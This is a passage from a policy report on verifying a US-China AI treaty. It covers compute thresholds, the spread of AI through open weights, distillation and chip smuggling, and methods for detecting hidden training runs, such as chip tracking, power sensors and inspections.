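Researchers disagree about how much these weaknesses matter. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so fast that existing thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would then test those models to decide what precautions each needs. The European Union's AI Act follows this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but a developer can argue that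 its model does not, and the European Commission can apply the same label to models below the threshold.

The filter works well when one regulator has authority over both stages. In a treaty between rivals, the second stage would be the weak point because someone would have to judge how dangerous a model is. Each government would have reasons to be lenient with its own companies and strict with the other's. The Scher draft avoids this by making the number final, but that would also prohibit many harmless models.

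### When governments can control dual-use goods

Governments have managed to limit some other technologies that, like AI, have both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) argues that whether governments succeed depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces.

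The more a weapon resembles its civilian counterpart, the more inspectors need to see. Satellites may be enough if the two look nothing alike, but if they look similar, inspectors have to enter facilities and study them closely. How widely a country uses the technology determines how much inspectors would learn that is unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors at an isolated plant see little except the plant, but if the technology is used throughout the country's military and economy, a close inspection may expose military plans and commercial secrets.

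| | Lightly integrated | Deeply integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Light monitoring is enough | Light monitoring is enough, so few secrets are at risk |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Close inspection is necessary and tolerable | Close inspection is necessary but exposes too much |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a dead zone for cooperation. An agreement there has either too little inspection to catch cheating or too much for governments to accept. Governments can tolerate close inspection of uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but few sites have them, and an inspector who measures the uranium there learns little about the rest of the country's military or economy.

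AI software seems to belong in the dead zone because inspecting a model's weights does not reveal their use, as Dodge and Hochberg point out, and companies and ministries are putting models into more of their work every year. On this theory, waiting makes a treaty harder to enforce, because AI becomes more integrated over time.

However, the two properties depend on what the rule covers, and governments can choose that. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, does not depend on what a model is for, and inspectors would visit data centres, which are far fewer than the offices and bases that use AI. This makes the problem more like the enrichment case, but only partly, because a large data centre may train one company's model while it serves millions of customers and perhaps an intelligence agency. Inspectors could therefore still see more than the host wants to show.

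### Rules that do not need to classify a model

The best reply to the claim that no one can classify AI is that a treaty may not have to, because it could apply to the chips, the training run or the company instead.

American policy has already moved in this direction. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security formally abolished 4E091 through a new rule that does not describe any model. The rule requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials need to know how powerful the chip is, who is renting it and where the parent company is based. A chip's maximum speed hardly changes after it leaves the factory, and a company's location is easier to establish than a model's capabilities.

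Even this rule depends partly on how AI is used. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, because the Bureau does not consider them a comparable threat. Someone will therefore have to check that a company renting chips for recommendations is not using them to train a frontier model.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes regulating the few companies that spend the most on developing AI, whatever the size of any one model. Such a rule would not become outdated when methods improved, and it could cover risks that arise before a model is released, such as a laboratory's use of AI to automate its own research. A company can shrink a training run to get under a threshold more easily than it can hide a billion dollars of spending from its investors, but this check would not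 apply to state laboratories, which have no investors.

| What the rule covers | What officials must establish | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Performance, location and user | Gains from better methods; chips that no one has registered |
| Training runs | Number of operations | Improvements after training; runs divided into parts |
| Companies | Spending, ownership and headquarters | Shell companies; secret state laboratories |
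| Model weights | Compute history or capability | Copies; anything published |

The first three have different gaps, so a treaty that combined them would be harder to evade than one that relied on any one of them. For example, a company that divided its training into small runs would still need the chips, and its spending would still stand out. The combined treaty would be weakest against a state project with unregistered chips and a secret budget, where the difficulty would be detecting the project more than defining what the treaty covers.

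Any of these rules would also need regular revision. A ministry can change its own list quickly. Washington published and enforced the November rule within three days, but the Wassenaar members took four years to agree on how to fix a single entry. A treaty that required Washington and Beijing to approve every change would probably be slower, and the side that benefited from the old wording could refuse each revision.

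## How fast does AI spread across borders?

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who have it to those who do not, takes months for AI models. A treaty that takes years to revise would have to keep up. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot had, within 93 days, reached a level previously associated with a closed American model. But the Moonshot model was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, a separate score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

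### How far behind the followers are

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measure how many months a new model lags behind the frontier. They test the model, find the older frontier model that performs about as well, and count the time between the two release dates.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method to hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared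 with six to ten months for most of 2025.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered more subjects and found the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In the spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the start of 2026, with a range of 4 to 14. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models from any country four months behind closed ones. A Mozilla report gave the same figure for Chinese open-weight models in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

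Other analysts compare test scores, which makes the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October it was around 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). No one can convert these percentages into months, and they depend heavily on which tests are used, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show.

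| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4% |
| Fixing bugs in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 16% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 48% |
| Exploiting known flaws in a browser engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 63% |

Two models that solve nearly every problem on a test will score about the same, even if one is much better at harder problems. Developers can also train on public tests, by accident or on purpose. CAISI wrote the program-rewriting test itself and has not published it, so the 48 per cent shortfall is probably a better guide to the real difference than the 1 per cent.

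The apparent gap between Chinese and American models also depends on who judges them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a text ranking by Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the newsletter writer scaling01, noted that even on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

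The gap also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, and each one matches a frontier model that is four months old. The follower is four months behind on release day, ten months behind just before its next release, and seven months behind on average. Testers usually measure the gap soon after a release, when it is smallest, and they cannot test the stronger models that companies keep in-house. Four to eight months is a fair estimate of the gap between the two countries' released models in mid-2026, but the gap was probably larger on the hardest work.

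### Published research and open weights

AI spreads fastest through publication. A research paper reaches every country on the day it is posted, and model weights take little longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill three terabytes, which would take about seven hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

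AI spreads in both directions between the United States and China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

Governments have done little to close this channel. The American entry for model weights and China's draft list both exempted published technology. Companies have done more, by keeping their methods secret. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size or how it was trained, and when it previewed o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and published an account of how to train such a model. OpenAI's secrecy had delayed competitors by only a few months, partly because o1's existence had already shown them that the approach worked.

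No one can undo the release of an open-weight model, and, as AISI points out, no one can monitor the copies that users run on private systems. A treaty could forbid future releases but could not recall models that are already public.

### Distillation

A developer that cannot get a rival's weights can still train its own model on the rival model's answers, a practice called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. They described the work in November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1.

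Larger operations also move little data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the text Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). American officials had already raised the issue privately in Chengdu in July, where Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Distillation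 is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

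Some evidence supports Washington's accusation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness at hacking also fits the accusation. This second piece of evidence is weak, because GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall. Z.ai has also made progress of its own. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, and the company says the model's new design lets 750 billion parameters match models with two to three trillion.

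The answer matters for enforcement because, if distillation is the main reason China's lag is short, American companies can lengthen their lead without China's consent by guarding their models better. If it is a minor reason, the lag will stay short even if companies stop distillation completely.

### Less computing for the same result

The Scher draft treaty assumes that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates a similar rate, with the computing needed halving about every eight months. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the yearly fall could be from 45 to 81 per cent.

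A follower can save more than this because copying takes less compute than discovery. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scored 147 on Epoch AI's index and took perhaps 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Four months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train any model Moonshot may have distilled. But even if Kimi K2 Thinking had used a tenth as much compute as Grok 4, a threshold based on the leader's compute would miss it.

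Governments have mostly not regulated this channel, though the Scher draft would restrict the research behind it. Export controls may even speed it up, since a company short of chips has more reason to use them efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts describe Chinese firms as prioritising efficiency, sometimes over performance.

### Chips, smuggled and rented

Chips take much longer to move across borders than files do. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but some buyers have obtained them through intermediaries in other countries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, almost nine times as many as Meta used to train its largest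 Llama 3.1 model. The range is wide because people know little about where chips go after the first sale.

Renting chips abroad is quicker than importing them, because a developer in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia over the internet. An American licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. In the earlier example, where each release starts four months behind, a twelve-month interval would raise the average lag from seven months to ten, and the lag just before a release from ten months to sixteen. The lag could grow even more, because a company with fewer chips might not catch up as far with each release. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may also be delayed further, to early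 2027 or later.

These forecasts come from unnamed people and were made only a week after the rule took effect. The rental market gives a little more evidence. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, and data centres in Asia began approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* pointed out that the US government and American laboratories were tightening access at the same time. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the chip rule or the safeguards against distillation contributed more.

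### Stolen weights

Theft could briefly eliminate the lag, because a thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the same model as its owner, perhaps before its release. People with permission to use the weights can also leak them. The weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public forum in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

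*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights and says companies would probably need government help to withstand the most capable states. Because weight files are large, a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them, as Anthropic has done since 2025. At ten megabits a second, three terabytes would take four weeks to copy out, which gives security staff time to notice.

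### People who change employers

Engineers know things that no file contains, such as which experiments failed, and that knowledge can spread as fast as they change jobs. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Such moves are normally legal, and California, where most leading American AI labs are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

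The law forbids taking documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while setting up his own company in China. Since 2022 the United States has also required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced chip factories in China. Hochberg and Gomez want a similar rule for AI engineers, but it could not make anyone forget what they know, and it might persuade some foreign researchers to go home.

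### Copying a capability and producing the next one

Open weights, distillation and theft transfer only what someone has already built. From 2023 to about the start of 2026, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index came from the United States, although Chinese developers copied quickly. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

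This weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. In the example, the United States has an eight-month lead and pauses for a year, and China gets ahead by secretly carrying on at its old pace. But if part of that pace came from copying, China would slow down once the Americans stopped producing anything new to copy. Chinese developers would quickly reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, then need their own ideas and far more computing power to go beyond it.

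It is uncertain how much a pause would slow developers that follow the leaders. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led a global ranking for coding agents in June, which suggests that Z.ai does more than follow. A pause would also not affect a project that already had its own methods and chips.

### Having a model and running it widely

A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of a three-trillion-parameter model needs at least 38 H100s, since each has 80 gigabytes of memory. At the price Scher and colleagues give, they would cost about $1.2 million. The 16 chips that their draft lets anyone keep without monitoring could not hold the model in memory, though they could easily run a smaller one distilled from it.

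A single copy of a model is enough to create some dangers. A run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the two Claude models it resembled. A criminal group could afford thousands of attempts, so a treaty meant to keep dangerous hacking tools from such groups would have to prevent the release of the model weights.

Gaining military or economic power from a model requires many more chips. A government that wanted 10,000 copies working on weapons research would need about 380,000 H100s, costing roughly $12 billion. So even after chip controls have failed to keep a rival from getting a model, they can still limit what the rival does with it.

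### How many countries a treaty would need

If the United States stopped alone, the measured lag implies a Chinese company would match the frontier within four to eight months. Both countries would therefore have to join at the start. They would also need help from the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and from countries that host large rented data centres, such as Malaysia. Britain and France might have to join early too, because Google DeepMind is based in London and the developer Mistral in Paris. That makes about nine governments, only two of which have companies that lead the field.

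Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier AI companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China, a group that keeps changing. The US government could monitor three companies fairly closely, but the Chinese government would have to restrain many, including some that were unimportant when it signed the treaty.

As training costs fell, more countries could then train models that the treaty forbids. Suppose the treaty banned any model as capable as one that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the computing needed to reach that capability fell by two-thirds every year. The table shows how many H100s a 100-day run would need at the speed Meta achieved, and what they would cost at today's price.

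| Years after signing | Computing needed | H100s for 100 days | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | $4.5 billion |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 | $500 million |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5,400 | $170 million |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1,800 | $56 million |

Public research computers already reach some of these sizes. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 comparable chips, which would be enough for the forbidden run after two years. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448, enough after three. As a rough guess, 15 or 20 countries could afford the run by the second year, and most of the world's 50 largest economies by the fourth.

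After four years, the run would still take about 13,000 chips at the slowest rate of improvement in Ho and colleagues' range, but fewer than 200 at the fastest. A treaty would slow this improvement if it stopped leading laboratories from developing better methods, or if it restricted research as the Scher draft does. But publishing those methods, as Plan A proposes, would help latecomers.

Besides money, a latecomer would need skilled engineers and chips, and a treaty that tracked chips could keep it from getting the chips. This would become harder each year, because inspectors who had to notice 145,000 missing chips when the treaty began would have to notice 1,800 missing chips four years later.

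## Would a secret AI project be found?

Inspectors can notice missing chips only if they know how many exist. A treaty that limits training therefore has to check where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether a large stock of them lies outside the inspection system. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on chips already under inspection than on finding undeclared sites, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first.

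### Finding the chips

The simplest method is on-site inspection. Each government would declare its data centres, and the other side's inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could start this immediately, whereas most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plain-language *Summary* (2026) compares the visits to those under the START nuclear treaties. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic interrupted them in 2020 and they never resumed.

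Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because very few companies can make the chips. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few factories to watch, the auditors proposed in Plan A could record nearly every new chip.

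Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and public sources link 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave around a million untraced. That is nearly seven times the 145,000 H100s needed for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The untraced chips probably belong to many different owners, but no one can yet show this.

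Governments with access to private sales records should do better than researchers using public ones. But even if they accounted for 98.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, as Plan A expects, about 300,000 would still be missing.

A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a question and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this among the methods that governments could build from existing technology but do not yet use to enforce export controls. It suggests that export controls would be a good place to test tools for a later treaty. MIRI warns that the security of current chips would not stop a well-resourced state from faking the reply.

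### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the owner has to show how it used them. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. The owner keeps a register of the jobs its chips run, and inspectors check it. The owner also shows that too little chip time is unexplained to allow a forbidden run.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At the speed Meta achieved, reaching the Scher draft's main limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, so inspectors have to account for more than 90 per cent of the month's chip-hours to rule out a forbidden run. If only 400,000 are unexplained, the operator passes. But if another 400,000 are missing the following month, the two gaps together are enough for a forbidden run, so inspectors would have to keep a running total.

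To check an entry, inspectors can run part of the declared job again and compare the results. They do not have to repeat much of it. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check k records at random, the chance that they catch at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record, even if there are billions of records (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). But the checks are difficult in practice. Each check means repeating a computation, and AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice. The computation also has to be repeated on computers that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

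#### Six layers of evidence

An operator could leave a job out of the register, so inspectors also need other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on equipment and three on people.

| Layer | What it would do | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
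| Features inside the chip | Log what the chip runs | Some security features on sale; no working prototype of a tamper-proof operation counter |
| Network taps | Capture data that passes between chips | Designs only |
| Power and other sensors | Compare a chip's physical activity with its declared work | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report a breach safely | Ready to set up; common in other industries |
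| Interviews | Question staff about their work | Ready to set up; weapons inspectors have used them |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use |

Having several layers of detection helps because a breach stays hidden only if all of them miss it. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of revealing a breach, the three that rely on people would together have a 66 per cent chance, and all six would have an 88 per cent chance. The 30 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the layers are completely independent, but in practice a very loyal workforce would weaken both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

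Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of any one layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. They also warn that a determined state could probably get around the equipment until researchers have improved it substantially, so for now a treaty would depend mostly on people.

#### Sensors on power cables

Researchers have recently made progress with sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip regularly stops to update the model's weights, which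 briefly changes the current it draws.

They then tried to disguise the training in four ways. Under three of the disguises, a detector that had not been trained on that disguise identified the training at least 99 per cent of the time. Under the fourth, it did so only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. A sensor first records the chip's supply current during permitted work, and a program then raises an alarm when the current looks different. The method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It can fail if the first recording is incomplete or dishonest, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording closely.

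These are good results for a cheap sensor that the operator does not control, but both experiments used one chip. If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands of sensors at once, but no one has tested this in a real data centre.

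#### Chips that count their own operations

A chip that securely counted its own operations would give more direct evidence than a sensor. One design would spread up to 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip and take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods by readiness and finds that those a treaty would need most, including this one, are the least mature.

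Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that enough chips would have them four years after that. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a run that takes 145,000 H100s today would take about 340 by mid-2032.

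External devices could arrive sooner because governments can add them to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says focused work might produce some of them in as little as several months, though installing them everywhere would take longer. Older chip factories could make the parts, and both governments could inspect them, whereas no one can fully examine a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it.

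The Oxford report concludes that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project, but these agreements do not restrict anyone's AI development. Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and also worked on Baker's, and Aaron Scher co-wrote both the Oxford report and the one with Thiergart, so the three reports are not fully independent evidence.

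### Looking for chips outside the system

Even a perfect audit of declared data centres would not rule out an undeclared one. In a 2024 review of ten verification methods, Akash Wasil and colleagues listed five that need little or no help from the suspected country: satellite and other remote images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The other five need its cooperation. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and two rely on chips that report their location or use.

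Analysts can recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which becomes heat, so it needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records can add to the evidence, but many factories and hospitals also use a lot of power day and night.

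#### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define a control's enforcement breaking point as the level of compute below which it no longer works. For detecting hidden sites, they put this at roughly 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. At Meta's speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If a forbidden run takes much more than that, a country would need either several years to complete it or a site large enough to be recognisable by satellite.

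The proposals they reviewed set very different limits. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10^25 FLOP, and the Scher draft sets it at 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how many H100s would reach each limit in a year.

| Limit | H100s needed | Power | Large enough for satellites to recognise? |
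|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 79 megawatts | Yes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.8 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.08 megawatts | No |

A stricter limit is therefore harder to police from outside. The looser limit of 10^27 FLOP would also become harder to police, because it would have to keep falling to cover equally capable models. If the computing those models need falls by two-thirds a year, the limit would have to drop below 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in slightly less than two years.

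The figure of 10,000 chips is a rough estimate based on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. It also applies only to sites that no one is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out that a government was hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they consider one at the upper end difficult to hide.

They expect controls on chip factories and declared data centres to last longer, because inspectors can check each chip there. If the system covered every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow and would slowly become outdated. This is a strong reason to start recording chips before a treaty exists, since each year without records adds to the number that someone would have to find later.

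For smaller sites, the best evidence may come from people, as it did with Biopreparat. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. An engineer in a country that punishes leaks severely would also need a safe way to report and probably refuge abroad.

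### Why governments refuse inspectors

Rivals could settle many doubts about cheating by letting each other inspect their military sites. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals usually don't allow this because inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more from exploiting what it learned than from keeping the deal. The earlier formula requires a chance of detection, p, of at least G / L to deter a breach. Suppose G / L is 40 per cent, and the host will refuse any inspection thorough enough to raise p above 30 per cent. Then no deal is possible, even if both governments would be better off with one. The model implies that if inspections revealed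 nothing else of military value, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Iraq shows how dangerous this trade-off can be. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. If China or the United States turned inspectors away from a data centre, its rival could wrongly conclude that a secret AI project was hidden there.

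The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the problem because they needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. British leaders feared that inspectors would discover how poorly supplied their forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Giant data centres are as easy to count as battleships, but this will help a treaty only while dangerous models need giant data centres.

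### Equipment that reveals only the agreed fact

One way to ease the trade-off is to build equipment that checks only one thing. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet visitors at their most secret sites. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At a Soviet factory that still made permitted missiles, the Americans used a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the arrangement could have missed some violations, but both governments found it good enough.

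Cankaya and colleagues have designed something similar for data centres. Their device would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and compute a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, but no one can practically use it to recover the data. The other government would receive only the hashes, and the operator could watch the line to confirm nothing else went out. If inspectors later asked about some of the traffic, the operator would submit the original data to a secure facility, where a matching hash would prove it was genuine.

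Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device exists only as a specification so far, and it would not help find a hidden data centre.

The secure facility is also still an idea. Harack and colleagues propose that rival governments build and guard a neutral data centre together. Each would submit encrypted data and learn only whether the other had followed the rules. This partly answers Chatham House's objection that China cannot give outsiders access to confidential weights, since no foreign official would see them. But the centre might have to process both countries' most valuable models, so a single security failure could be disastrous.

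An independent inspectorate could also keep what it learned confidential, as long as both sides trusted it. Governments have a reason to distrust such a body, because the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq.

These methods suit data centres much better than weapons. An armed drone carries its software with it, and few governments would let a rival examine how the drone chooses targets. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is hard to verify for much the same reason.

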